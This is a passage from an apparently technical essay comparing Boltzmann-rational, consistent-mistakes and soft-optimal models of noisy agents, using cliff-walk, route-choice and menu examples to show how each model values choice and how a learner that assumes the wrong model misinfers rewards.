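In case (c), the drop is as dangerous as in case (a), and the inland path's total reward is still 1 lower than the edge path's. The only change is that each inland step now offers two equally good actions, such as walking on the left or the right side of a wide track. This makes no difference to the Boltzmann-rational and consistent-mistakes walkers, since neither action is a mistake. But the soft-optimal walker receives a bonus of log 2, about 0.69, at every inland step. Over ten steps the bonus adds up to 6.9, far more than the 1 lost in reward, so this walker takes the edge path only about once in 380 walks.

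The soft-optimal walker goes inland in case (c) because there are more good options there. This looks like fear of heights, but the walker is as willing as the others to take the edge path in case (a), and more willing in case (b), where slips are common. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes such an agent as seeking states where high entropy goes together with high reward.

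In the G-learning grid, an agent far from the cliff has several nearly harmless moves at each step, as in case (c), so an information cost and an entropy bonus both favour the longer route. Their effects differ when the inland path offers no choice. A walker with G-learning's formula and β = 1 would take the edge path 0.3% of the time in case (a), 3% in case (b) and 0.3% in case (c), because the information cost penalises near-certainty on the edge but is zero on a path with only one action. Fox and colleagues' experiment is therefore not evidence that soft-optimal agents avoid cliffs in general.

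With β = 1 and no discounting, a soft-optimal agent on the textbook grid would have no reason ever to reach the goal. Each choice between four harmless moves brings a bonus of log 4, or about 1.4, while each step subtracts only 1, so the agent could keep gaining by wandering around at a safe distance from the cliff. The worked example rules this out because both paths have ten steps.

*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a small example with the same structure as case (c). The agent picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state and any other number to a bad one. In either state, the agent then picks a second number from the same range. In the bad state, every choice earns a reward of −1. In the good state, a number between −0.1 and 0.1 earns a reward of 1, and any other number earns a reward of −20.

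An agent that can aim precisely should go to the good state. With a continuous range of actions, the width of the range of good actions matters in the same way as the number of good actions in case (c). The range is 0.2 wide in the good state and 2 wide in the bad state, where all actions are equally good. If we set β to 1 and ignore the slight discounting, the soft-optimal value is log 0.2 + 1 ≈ −0.6 for the good state and log 2 − 1 ≈ −0.3 for the bad one. A soft-optimal agent therefore goes to the bad state about 58% of the time. The other two models go to the good state 88% of the time, because the loss of 20 is too rare under a softmax to matter.

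Zhang and colleagues trained two standard algorithms on this problem. Soft actor-critic, which includes an entropy bonus, settled on the middle of the range that leads to the bad state. Proximal policy optimisation, their example of a method without the bonus, learned to go to the good state. The researchers also prove that extra states can be added to any decision problem with continuous actions so that the truly optimal policy stays the same but the soft-optimal agent follows the worst policy in the original problem.

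The same thing happened in simulated control tasks. Soft actor-critic did worse than proximal policy optimisation at steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) and controlling a four-legged robot. In one situation, the vehicle was about to leave its path and only a narrow range of steering and braking would bring it back. Soft actor-critic steered it further away, towards states where its policy was more random and the entropy bonus therefore higher. When Zhang and colleagues used the same recorded experience to estimate values without the bonus, the best action was to steer back.

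Soft actor-critic and proximal policy optimisation differ in more than the entropy bonus, so comparing them is not enough to show that the bonus caused soft actor-critic's poor behaviour. Zhang and colleagues therefore changed soft actor-critic to use the ordinary values wherever they differed greatly from the soft ones. This mostly corrected its behaviour in the vehicle and quadrotor tasks. In other tasks the bonus helped. When the goal lay behind a wall, soft actor-critic found a way around it, while proximal policy optimisation got stuck.

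## Is the randomness a mistake or something the agent values?

At the second junction in the earlier example, with β at 0.2 per minute, a driver takes the 7-minute route on 83% of trips and the 15-minute route on 17%. On the slower trips, the driver may have had a reason to go that way, such as a parcel to drop off, or may have misjudged the routes.

The same formula can describe randomness as a mistake or as something the agent values. Each option i has a usual value u_i, which a random term ε_i raises or lowers on each occasion, and the agent picks the option with the highest u_i + ε_i. If the random terms are independent and follow the same Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail), the choice probabilities follow a softmax. The term ε_i could be a passing taste, in which case the option really is worth u_i + ε_i on that occasion, or an error of judgement, in which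 case the option is worth u_i and the agent misjudges it. Ke (2018) points out in *Rational expectation of mistakes and a measure of error-proneness* that the two interpretations seem to imply identical behaviour in a single choice.

The two interpretations imply different behaviour one step earlier, when the person decides whether to go to the junction and doesn't yet know the random terms. Someone with passing tastes will get the option they like best that day, so the junction is worth the expected maximum of u_i + ε_i. Someone who makes errors will get u_i for whichever option they pick, so the junction is worth the average of the u_i, weighted by how often they pick each one.

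### Passing tastes

John Rust used passing tastes in a 1987 model of when a bus company's maintenance manager replaced engines. Economists call models of this kind dynamic discrete choice models. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) explains that the agent chooses optimally given random terms that the agent sees and the analyst does not.

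Rust's agent behaves exactly like the soft-optimal demonstrator. Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, set out the identity behind this. If the Gumbel terms have mean zero and scale 1/β, then

E[max (u_i + ε_i)] = (1/β) log Σ exp(β u_i).

The right-hand side is the soft-optimal value of a state, so Van der Laan and colleagues treat Rust's model and maximum-entropy reward inference as one model.

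Under the taste interpretation, the entropy bonus is the average random term of the option a person picks. People pick a usually unattractive option only when its random term is large. If they pick an option with probability p, its random term averages −(1/β) log p on the occasions when they pick it. The driver's reasons for taking the slow route are therefore worth 8.9 minutes on average on the days when the driver takes it. On the other days, the random term of the fast route averages 0.9 minutes. The average over all trips is 2.3 minutes, which is the entropy bonus calculated earlier. A driver with passing tastes makes no mistakes at the second junction and is right to value the junction above the 7-minute route alone.

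In economics, a menu is the set of options a person will later choose from. If the randomness reflects passing tastes, a larger menu is always worth more, because the person may turn out to like an added option best. This assumes that tastes are drawn independently for each option, even when the options hardly differ. In the cliff example, a walker on the wide inland track would have a new preference between its left and right sides at every step, on the same scale as any preference between the two paths.

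Fudenberg and Strzalecki also point out that an agent in Rust's model who discounts the future prefers to choose early, even when the choice only settles what will happen much later. Every action has a random term, and the term of the chosen action is positive on average, so the agent benefits from the act of choosing and wants that benefit sooner. This is odd because someone whose tastes may change would want to keep their options open and choose late.

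### Mistakes

*Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1998) models noisy choice in games with several moves. It treats each decision point as if a separate agent acted there, so players expect noise in their own later moves as well as in their opponents'. The paper applies this model to data from the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or let the prize money grow. Expected noise could explain behaviour that researchers had previously attributed to altruism.

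Ke named the consistent-mistakes model and traced the error-based value of a menu to McKelvey and Palfrey. Ke asked what pattern of choices would show that a person values menus this way. In Ke's setting, the person chooses a menu and then picks a lottery (a set of known prizes with known probabilities) from it. The person may err at both stages. An observer can still identify the person's true preferences from how often they make each choice. The person prefers lottery p to lottery q if they pick p more often than q against the same alternatives.

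Ke's main axiom is called rational expectation of mistakes. Suppose a person picks p from a menu 90% of the time and q 10% of the time. Ke constructs a lottery that gives p with probability 90% and q with probability 10%, with no choice left to make. The axiom requires the person to choose among menus with the same probabilities as among the lotteries constructed from them. People who satisfy it know how often they will err, and care only about what they end up with.

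The other axioms are more familiar. For example, every option has some chance of being picked, and the person's true preferences obey the independence axiom of expected-utility theory. Ke proves that choices satisfy all six axioms exactly when there are a utility function U and an increasing function φ such that

U(menu) = Σ ρ_i U(p_i),

where ρ_i, the probability of picking lottery p_i, is proportional to φ(U(p_i)). The same φ governs the choice among menus. The consistent-mistakes demonstrator of reward inference is the special case φ(u) = exp(βu).

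In this special case, only the difference between two utilities affects how often a person errs. Ke tested this on PhD students at the University of Michigan, about 50 in 2015 and about 50 in 2016. Each year, about 45 preferred a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The students also chose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. About 35 took the gamble. The difference in expected utility is the same in both questions, so a softmax with a fixed β predicts the same split. Ke suggests that people may err more when all the options are good, although a special liking for certainty would also explain the shift.

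### Why improving a bad option can make a menu worse

Suppose that β is 1 and a menu contains one option worth 2 and another worth −10. A consistent-mistakes person almost never picks the bad option, so the menu is worth 2. If the better option rises to 2.1 and the worse one to 1, the person picks the worse one 25% of the time, and the menu is worth only 1.825 even though both options have improved. This happens because a terrible option is easier to avoid than a slightly inferior one, as in the cliff example. The example is Ke's, with −10 in place of an option that gets worse without limit.

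For any softmax, a small improvement to option i changes the consistent-mistakes value of the menu at the rate

ρ_i × (1 + β(u_i − U)), where U is the value of the whole menu.

The rate of change is negative when the option is worse than the menu's average by more than 1/β. For a soft-optimal agent, the rate is ρ_i, which is always positive.

Ke also proves that no way of valuing menus can meet three reasonable conditions at once:

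- Improving one option without worsening the other makes a two-option menu better.
- A menu is worth no more than its best option and no less than its worst.
- An option that gets worse without limit eventually stops mattering.

The proof starts with two equally good options. The condition about best and worst options implies that the menu is worth the same as either of them. If one option gets steadily worse, the menu must keep losing value, but it must also return to its original value once the bad option stops mattering.

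Each model of a noisy agent violates one of the conditions. For a consistent-mistakes agent, improving an option can lower the value of the menu. For a Boltzmann-rational agent, improving any option but the best doesn't change the menu's value. A soft-optimal agent values a menu of two equally good options more than a menu with only one of them.

### Is being able to choose worth something?

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) defends the soft-optimal agent by distinguishing chance from choice. Expected-utility theory requires a lottery's value to be the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' values. If an agent's own noisy choice counts as a lottery, the choice must have the consistent-mistakes value, and adding an entropy bonus breaks the rule. Pitis applies the rule only to randomness in the environment, arguing that an agent making its own choice has more than a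 lottery because it could still do something else.

Ke and Pitis therefore disagree about the choice between a menu and a lottery that gives each item as often as the person would pick it from the menu. Ke's decision-maker is indifferent, but Pitis's agent values the menu more, by exactly the entropy bonus, which would be 2.3 minutes at the driver's second junction.

Pitis derives the softmax and the bonus from the same axioms. He assumes that the ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the difference between their Q-values. For three actions a, b and c, the ratio for a and c equals the ratio for a and b times the ratio for b and c, while the corresponding differences add. The ratio must therefore be an exponential function of the difference, which gives the softmax.

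To derive the bonus, Pitis assumes that the probability of an action depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it, which he calls Value IIA, after the independence of irrelevant alternatives. He also assumes that improving an action never lowers the menu's value. A menu of three actions must have the same value regardless of the order in which they are added, and Pitis shows that this holds only if removing an action with probability p lowers the menu's value by −(1/β) log(1 − p). Adding up these losses as the menu grows gives the soft-optimal value.

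By this rule, the driver would lose 0.9 minutes if the slow route at the second junction were closed, whereas a consistent-mistakes driver would gain 1.3 minutes.

The axioms exclude the consistent-mistakes agent from the start, because they don't allow an extra option to do harm. They therefore give someone who thinks human randomness is error no reason to change their mind. Pitis offers them as rules for designing agents rather than as a description of people. He acknowledges that he takes the value of choice as a premise and that the axioms don't explain it.

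He accepts the premise because an agent that can still choose can adapt, for instance to better estimates. This is a good reason to keep options open when there is something left to learn. But the agent receives the same bonus even when it knows everything about the problem, and the ordinary value of a state already includes the benefit of choosing after seeing what has happened.

Pitis mentions that the bonus could also come from an agent repeatedly taking the maximum of noisy value estimates. The agent's errors may end up roughly following a Gumbel distribution, which would produce both the softmax and the soft-optimal value. Such an agent would be making mistakes but valuing its future as if its errors were real advantages.

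### Choice aversion

Fudenberg and Strzalecki let agents differ in how much they value having a choice. In their model, a menu of n options is worth its soft-optimal value minus (κ log n)/β, where κ measures the agent's aversion to choice. The agent is soft-optimal when κ = 0. When κ = 1, the menu's value becomes the mellowmax of its options' values, so two equally good options are worth the same as one.

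In one example, a student can start work now or go to college and choose between two jobs later. If everything else is equal and the student hardly discounts the future, the student goes to college 67% of the time with κ = 0, 50% with κ = 1 and 33% with κ = 2. An agent that is averse enough to choice, with κ of at least 1, also prefers to put decisions off.

*Recursive Stochastic Choice* (2012), an earlier version of the 2015 paper, compares two agents that both anticipate their future randomness. One always likes more options, and the other, called "error-averse", dislikes undesirable ones. In the 2015 paper, the error-averse agent is the case κ = 1. It wants to add an option only if it would pick that option more often than a uniformly random chooser would.

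Despite its name, the error-averse agent differs from the consistent-mistakes agent. The table gives the value of some small menus with β = 1.

| Options in the menu | Soft-optimal (κ = 0) | Consistent-mistakes | Error-averse (κ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 and 2 | 2.69 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 and 1 | 2.31 | 1.73 | 1.62 |
| 2 and −10 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.31 |

Adding a terrible option does not make the consistent-mistakes agent worse off, but it hurts the error-averse agent more than adding a mediocre one does. In Ke's terms, the error-averse agent does not satisfy the condition that a hopeless option stops mattering. Fudenberg and Strzalecki interpret this loss as the effort of paying attention. Choosing at random takes no effort, and the agent needs more effort the further it departs from random choice. They write that they would sometimes prefer one great option alone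 to the same option with several awful ones, because choosing takes effort and people make mistakes. Effort fits the model better than mistakes do.

In 2015 they knew of no data on how many people prefer larger menus or earlier decisions. In *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, Dean and McNeill (2014) found that 48% of subjects in an experiment with menus of work contracts strictly preferred flexibility.

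### Foreseeing one's own random choice

Whether people foresee their later randomness is a separate question from whether they like it. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, consider a diner who picks a restaurant before knowing whether they will want salad or steak. An observer sees which menus the diner prefers and how often the diner later orders each dish.

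Ahn and Sarver prove that the diner foresees every later taste exactly when two conditions hold. The diner must sometimes order any dish that makes a menu more attractive, and any dish the diner sometimes orders, other than to break a tie, must make the menu more attractive. A diner who sees no benefit in having salad on the menu but sometimes orders it has overlooked a taste. If the randomness reflects changing tastes, the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator makes a similar oversight, because it values a later state by its usual best option and ignores the days when something else will be better.

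This test of foresight works only if the randomness comes from the agent's tastes rather than from mistakes, because Ahn and Sarver assume that a larger menu is never worse. A diner who knows that they sometimes order salad by mistake would prefer a menu without it. Their model excludes this diner, even though the diner foresees the later choice perfectly.

### Does the entropy bonus make an agent avoid fragile plans?

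Skalse and Abate defend the soft-optimal model as a description of people by arguing that someone with limited abilities is less likely to use a strategy that is "highly sensitive to mistakes". Their example is a traveller who takes the direct train. This argument is about error, but in the soft-optimal model randomness is a benefit to the agent. Whether the model still produces the behaviour they describe depends on the alternatives.

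The next table shows how often each traveller takes the more fragile route, where a single mistake causes a longer delay. It uses the earlier numbers, with β at about 0.073 per minute. The percentages follow from the models' definitions.

| Choice | Boltzmann-rational | Consistent-mistakes | Soft-optimal | Error-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) 55 minutes with two changes, each costing 30 minutes if missed, or a direct train taking 60 | 59% | 48% | 64% | 31% |
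| (b) The same, but the direct train has two equally good carriages to choose from | 59% | 48% | 47% | 31% |
| (c) Two equally fast routes with two changes each; a missed change costs 30 minutes on one and 10 on the other | 50% | 51% | 36% | 36% |

In case (a), Skalse and Abate's own example, the soft-optimal traveller is the least cautious of the four because only the changes earn a bonus. More generally, when an error-prone plan is compared with one that leaves no choices open, a soft-optimal agent always finds the error-prone plan more attractive than a Boltzmann-rational agent does.

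In case (b), the soft-optimal traveller looks cautious only because the choice of carriage is worth 9.5 minutes, since the connections are as risky as before.

Case (c) supports Skalse and Abate. Both routes involve the same number of choices, and the soft-optimal traveller prefers the one where mistakes cause shorter delays. The consistent-mistakes traveller has little preference between them. This traveller misses 32% of changes when a miss adds 10 minutes and 10% when a miss adds 30, so the expected delays on the two routes are about 6.5 and 6 minutes.

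The entropy bonus therefore accounts for an agent avoiding fragile plans when the safer plan offers as many options at each step and its wrong options do less harm. It also favours a safer plan that has more good options, whether or not the agent prefers that plan because of possible mistakes. It fails to account for the agent's preference when a plan is safe because it leaves the agent no choices to get wrong.

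The error-averse traveller avoids the fragile route in all three cases, so a penalty on menu size comes closer to what Skalse and Abate describe. But this traveller would also give up as much as 9.5 minutes to avoid a change where the wrong choice is so bad that nobody would make it.

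## What happens when a learner assumes the wrong kind of agent?

In case (b) of the two-path example, each slip on the edge path lowers the reward by 1.28. The consistent-mistakes walker takes that path on only 14% of walks, although it is better by 1 for anyone who doesn't slip. Suppose a learner observes this walker to infer how the two paths compare in reward. The learner is given that β is 1. It can also calculate the loss from a slip, because the walker slips at 22% of edge steps and that rate corresponds to a loss of 1.28 under all three models. It then has to infer only the gap between the paths.

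In each model, the log-odds of the edge path (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the inland path's) equal the gap in reward plus a correction for later noise. Over ten edge steps, the correction is 0 for a Boltzmann-rational walker, −2.8 for a consistent-mistakes walker and +2.5 for a soft-optimal one. A 14% chance of taking the edge path corresponds to log-odds of −1.8. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality makes no correction, so it concludes that the inland path is better by 1.8, when the edge path is actually better. A learner that assumes soft optimality expects an entropy bonus to attract the walker to the edge path, so it infers a larger reward gap from the walker's avoidance and concludes that the inland path is better by 4.2.

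The table gives the inferred advantage of the edge path for every pairing. The true advantage is always 1.

| Demonstrator | Takes the edge | Learner assumes Boltzmann-rational | Learner assumes consistent-mistakes | Learner assumes soft-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | 73% | 1 | 3.8 | −1.5 |
| Consistent-mistakes | 14% | −1.8 | 1 | −4.2 |
| Soft-optimal | 97% | 3.5 | 6.2 | 1 |

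When a learner treats a Boltzmann-rational walker as a consistent-mistakes one, it assumes the walker foresaw a loss of 2.8 from slips and usually took the edge anyway. It therefore estimates the loss from the detour at nearly four times its true value.

More data makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer. After seven walks by the consistent-mistakes walker, one of them along the edge, the Boltzmann-rational learner favours −1.8 over the true value by about 200 to 1. Checking the fit doesn't reveal the error either, because each learner in the consistent-mistakes row predicts both the 14% and the 22% exactly.

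The error becomes visible when the terrain changes. If a handrail makes slipping impossible, the consistent-mistakes walker will walk along the edge 73% of the time. The Boltzmann-rational learner still predicts 14%, and the soft-optimal learner predicts 1%. A robot that never slips and acts on the Boltzmann-rational learner's reward function would always go inland, which scores 1 lower than the edge under the walker's own reward function.

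In an essay on reward inference with a wrong model of the agent, Steinhardt and Evans give another case in which good predictions hide a bad inference. Someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A learner that infers that the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly, and one that infers the goal but gets a detail of the plan wrong may well predict fewer days correctly.

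### How caution comes to look like a taste or a ban

Many learners represent a reward function by giving each kind of place a number. In case (b), the Boltzmann-rational learner has to explain 2.8 of extra reluctance, which it can attribute only to the ten edge steps. It therefore gives each step a penalty of 0.28, as if the walker disliked heights. But 0.28 is the average loss per step from the walker's own slips, so a steadier walker with the same tastes would avoid the edge less.

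If the edge path were longer, with forty such steps, and still better by 1, the consistent-mistakes walker would take it about once in 25,000 walks. A learner that had recorded a few hundred walks would probably never have seen the walker take it, and might reasonably conclude that the path was forbidden.

Steinhardt and Evans describe a similar mistake about an agent's abilities. If a learner wrongly believes that someone could take an action, it may infer that they strongly prefer not to take it. The Boltzmann-rational learner assumes the walker can choose a plan of ten steps with no slips. The walker can start that plan, but would complete it without a slip on only 9% of attempts.

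The misreading is largest when slips are minor. In case (a), where a slip carries a penalty of 10, the Boltzmann-rational and consistent-mistakes learners agree about the edge. A learner that assumes soft optimality can also go wrong beside a cliff. In case (c), where each inland step offers two equally good actions, the Boltzmann-rational and consistent-mistakes walkers both take the edge 73% of the time. The soft-optimal learner assumes that the walkers value the choice of inland steps at 6.9, so it infers that the edge path is better by 7.9 instead of 1.

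### What the two standard models can recover

Skalse and Abate ask what a learner can recover from unlimited data. They begin with a learner whose model is right. Two reward functions produce the same Boltzmann-rational policy, they prove, exactly when they differ by a combination of two changes:

- Potential shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a route, the additions cancel except at the two ends.
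- S′-redistribution alters the rewards for the possible outcomes of an action without altering the action's expected reward.

The same statement has been proved for soft-optimal policies, with the same two changes. Neither change affects how policies rank in the environment where the learner watched the demonstrator, so a learner with the right model recovers the full ranking there. Both models leave exactly the same ambiguity, so ambiguity is no reason to prefer either one.

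This guarantee does not extend to other environments. If any transition probability changes, even a learner with the right model of the demonstrator may infer a reward function with the wrong optimal policies, because S′-redistribution preserves an action's expected reward only under the original probabilities.

Skalse and Abate use two standards to judge a learner whose model of the demonstrator is wrong. The looser one requires the inferred reward function to have the same optimal policies as the true one, and the stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order. A model is robust to another kind of demonstrator, by either standard, if three conditions hold: the learner meets the standard for every reward function the demonstrator might have, it also meets the standard on data generated by its own model, and that model can produce every policy the demonstrator might follow.

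By the looser standard, the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates another kind of demonstrator if and only if that demonstrator always gives every action some probability and, in every state, its likeliest actions are exactly the optimal ones. The consistent-mistakes walker in case (b) breaks this condition, since it takes the better path only 14% of the time. So does the soft-optimal walker in case (c), at 0.3%. (The theorem requires a discount factor below 1, but one close enough to 1 hardly changes these figures.)

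By the stricter standard, the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates only Boltzmann-rational demonstrators with a different β, and the soft-optimal model tolerates only soft-optimal demonstrators with a different entropy weight. The β or weight may even vary with the reward function. So neither model tolerates data from the other kind of demonstrator, except in environments so simple that both kinds behave alike.

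Skalse and Abate found no intuitive description of what the soft-optimal model tolerates by the looser standard, but another of their results shows whether it tolerates the Boltzmann-rational model. If two models can produce the same set of policies, either each tolerates the other or neither does. Both of these models can produce any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. Since the Boltzmann-rational learner can fail on soft-optimal data, the soft-optimal learner can fail on Boltzmann-rational data, as it does when it infers −1.5 in case (b).

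A model fails these tests if even one reward function causes trouble, so failure doesn't show how bad a typical error is. Skalse and Abate also measure the error as a distance between reward functions, from 0 if they rank policies identically to 1 if they rank them in reverse. On this measure, no continuous model of the demonstrator, including both standard ones, can guarantee an error below 1, however closely the demonstrator's policy matches the model's. The proof uses people who are nearly indifferent to every outcome. Someone who very slightly likes the edge and someone who very slightly dislikes it both choose nearly at random, so a tiny error in the model can make the learner mistake one for the other. Skalse and Abate think such reward functions are unlikely in practice.

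Similarly, if the learner is even slightly wrong about the transition probabilities the demonstrator plans with, or about the discount factor, neither standard model can guarantee an error below 0.5. For the discount factor, this holds in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

### How much a wrong model matters in simulations

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they first prove a discouraging result. For any problem with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, there is a demonstrator whose action probabilities are arbitrarily close to the model's, but for whom the learner's squared error is more than half the largest possible. This holds even if every recorded action must be the demonstrator's most likely one. But the construction is contrived,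 because it changes the demonstrator's behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the data.

Their second theorem excludes such cases by assuming that policies are strongly log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards at no less than some rate c. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most 2/c times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the assumed policy from the true one, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. A more accurate model of the demonstrator therefore gives a tighter limit on the error.

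The consistent-mistakes model does not satisfy this assumption. Hong and colleagues explain that the assumption fails if an action can become less popular and then more popular again as a reward parameter rises. The consistent-mistakes walker's use of the edge path falls from 73% to 14% as the penalty for a slip rises from 0 to 1.28, then returns to 73% as the penalty reaches 10. A learner that knows only that this walker takes the edge path 40% of the time can't tell whether the penalty is 0.34 or 3. To find out, it would have to watch the walker on the edge path, where the slip rate is 42% if the penalty is 0.34 and 5% if it is 3.

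Hong and colleagues also ran simulations in three grid worlds. An agent could stop at a small nearby reward or go on past lava to a larger one, and 30% of its moves went in an unintended direction. Some simulated people underestimated that percentage and others were short-sighted, but the learner assumed they had neither bias. The error in its inferred reward grew with the difference between its model and the person's behaviour, and small differences did not lead to large errors.

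They found the same with ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a craft onto a landing pad. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner's estimate of where the players wanted to land improved as the researchers blended more of the players' actual behaviour into its model.

Skalse and Abate object to how Hong and colleagues measure error. Doubling every reward can produce a large squared error without changing any preference between policies. Two reward functions with tiny values can also have a small squared error but rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate further object that Hong and colleagues do not settle whether log-concavity usually holds.

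Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found much larger errors. They simulated people with known biases in 20 small random decision problems, with 64 possible reward functions in each. A learner that wrongly assumed ordinary noisy planning could do worse than one that ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. In a grid world, for example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward because the large one lies beyond their planning horizon. The learner assumes they considered both and infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one.

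The learner could avoid this without a perfect model. In many cases it did much better once it assumed the right type of bias, even if it assumed the wrong strength. Confusing one form of short-sightedness with another also did less harm than assuming noisy planning.

The two teams' results are compatible, because Hong and colleagues' theorem guarantees a small error only when the model is nearly right. In case (b), the Boltzmann-rational model predicts 73% where the walker's actual rate is 14%, so the theorem does not guarantee a small error there.

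Neither team tested a demonstrator who differed from the learner's model only in whether they anticipated their own noise. Both teams call their noisy planner "Boltzmann", but Hong and colleagues use the soft-optimal formula and Chan and colleagues use the consistent-mistakes one.

Chan and colleagues also found that a bias can help a learner that models it correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whichever one they had, so the learner learned almost nothing about their rewards. Drivers who planned three steps ahead ran off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, which removed half of the learner's uncertainty. Anticipating one's own slips can be informative in the same way, because it makes the consistent-mistakes walker's first choice depend on how bad a slip would be.

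### Recent work on imperfect demonstrators

A related question is whether people foresee that their preferences will change. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a person deciding whether to buy a gym membership. The membership costs 1, exercising at the next step costs 16, and a benefit of 30 arrives one step after that. The person discounts hyperbolically, dividing a reward t steps away by 1 + t. Before buying the membership, they value the whole plan at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. Once at the gym, they value exercising at −16 + 15 = −1, so they would rather go home.

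A naive person buys the membership and then doesn't exercise, while a sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't buy it. Suppose a learner knows the two costs, sees the sophisticated person decline, and assumes that they are naive. As with the walker's slips, the learner mistakes foresight for a weaker desire. It infers that the benefit is worth less than 27, because a naive person would buy the membership if the benefit were worth more.

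Even a learner that assumes the right kind of agent may not be able to infer the optimal policy. Skalse and Abate show that when people don't discount exponentially, their behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information to identify it.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses no model of noise. The learner receives an upper limit on how far each demonstrator's average total reward falls short of the best possible, and keeps only the reward functions consistent with all of these limits.

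In case (b), the consistent-mistakes walker falls short of the best possible total by 1.26 and the Boltzmann-rational walker by 2.30. If the learner knows the penalty for a slip and these limits on each walker's shortfall, the first walker's behaviour is consistent with any advantage of the edge path between −6.0 and 1. The second walker's behaviour narrows the range to between −0.37 and 1. (Kim and colleagues also rescale rewards, which this calculation leaves out.) Both ranges include the true value, and the learner needed no assumption about what either walker foresaw. But the learner still can't tell which path is better, and limits that were too tight would have excluded the true value.

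Kim and colleagues prove that for some sets of demonstrations, their method's error can be made arbitrarily small, while the error of a maximum-entropy learner, even one with a separate β for each demonstrator, stays above a fixed amount. A learner that works from rankings of the demonstrators fails in the same way.

### An observation that separates the models

All three learners can fit the same walks in case (b) because each can infer a different reward gap. An experimenter can remove this flexibility by changing how error-prone a later choice is, keeping the rewards fixed, and checking whether the earlier choice changes. The next table does this for case (b), keeping the walker's β at 1 for the choice of path and changing only the β for the steps along the edge.

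| β on the edge path | Chance of a slip per step | Boltzmann-rational walker takes the edge | Consistent-mistakes | Soft-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35% | 73% | 3% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 22% | 73% | 14% | 97% |
| 3 | 2% | 73% | 67% | 74% |

As slips become rarer, the consistent-mistakes walker chooses the edge path more often, the soft-optimal walker chooses it less often, and the Boltzmann-rational walker doesn't change. The experimenter doesn't need to know how much the walker likes either path, because a fixed reward gap between them doesn't affect the change in log-odds. When β on the edge path goes from 1 to 3, the log-odds of choosing that path rise by 2.5 for the consistent-mistakes walker and fall by 2.4 for the soft-optimal one. A rise of less than 2.5 would suggest that the person foresees only some of their slips.

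The change has to affect choice noise. Clearer markings could do this by making the right step easier to recognise. Ice on the path would not help, because all three walkers allow for execution noise. The walker must know about the markings before choosing a path, or even a walker with perfect foresight won't react. The markings also mustn't make the walk more pleasant, since that would change the rewards.

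The penalty for slipping must also not be too large. If each slip carries a penalty of 10, raising β on the edge path from 1 to 3 leaves all three walkers at 73%.

### What observers infer from danger

People who watch others also have to decide what caution implies about preferences, and they seem to start early. In *Dangerous Ground*, Liu, Pepe and colleagues (2022) showed 32 thirteen-month-old infants an animated agent that jumped over trenches to reach one of two goals. The infants first saw a ball fall into each trench and break into more pieces in the deeper ones. For one goal, the agent jumped a shallow trench but refused a medium one. For the other, it jumped the medium trench but refused a deep one. The jumps looked identical and never failed.

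The researchers then removed the trenches and let the agent choose between the goals. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect. The infants in this study looked for 24.6 seconds on average when the agent chose the goal for which it had risked less, and 21.5 seconds when it chose the other (p = 0.039). They seem to have inferred how much the agent wanted each goal from how much danger it was willing to face to reach it.

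In two further experiments, infants of about the same age expected the agent to choose the less dangerous action. Ten-month-olds did not succeed consistently on the same tasks. Gjata, Ullman and colleagues (2022) found in *What Could Go Wrong* that adults and children use the degree of danger and reward to make fine-grained predictions about other people.

The infants evidently expect an agent to take account of failures that never happen. But they may be thinking of a jump that falls short, which is execution noise that a Boltzmann-rational agent would also allow for. A deeper trench also makes a fall worse without making it more likely. A wider trench would make a fall more likely, but 19 adults in a pilot study by Liu and colleagues judged that wider trenches also take more effort to jump. An experiment to test whether infants expect agents to foresee their own bad choices would have to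 vary how easily the agent picks the wrong action while keeping the drop and the effort the same.

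## Do people allow for their own imprecision when they move?

Nobody can touch exactly the spot they aim at every time. If someone taps quickly at the same dot on a screen a hundred times, the taps form a small cloud around it. The width of this cloud is the person's scatter. If touching a nearby spot loses money, the person does better to aim a little to the other side of the dot, and the best distance depends on their scatter.

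### Aiming next to a penalty

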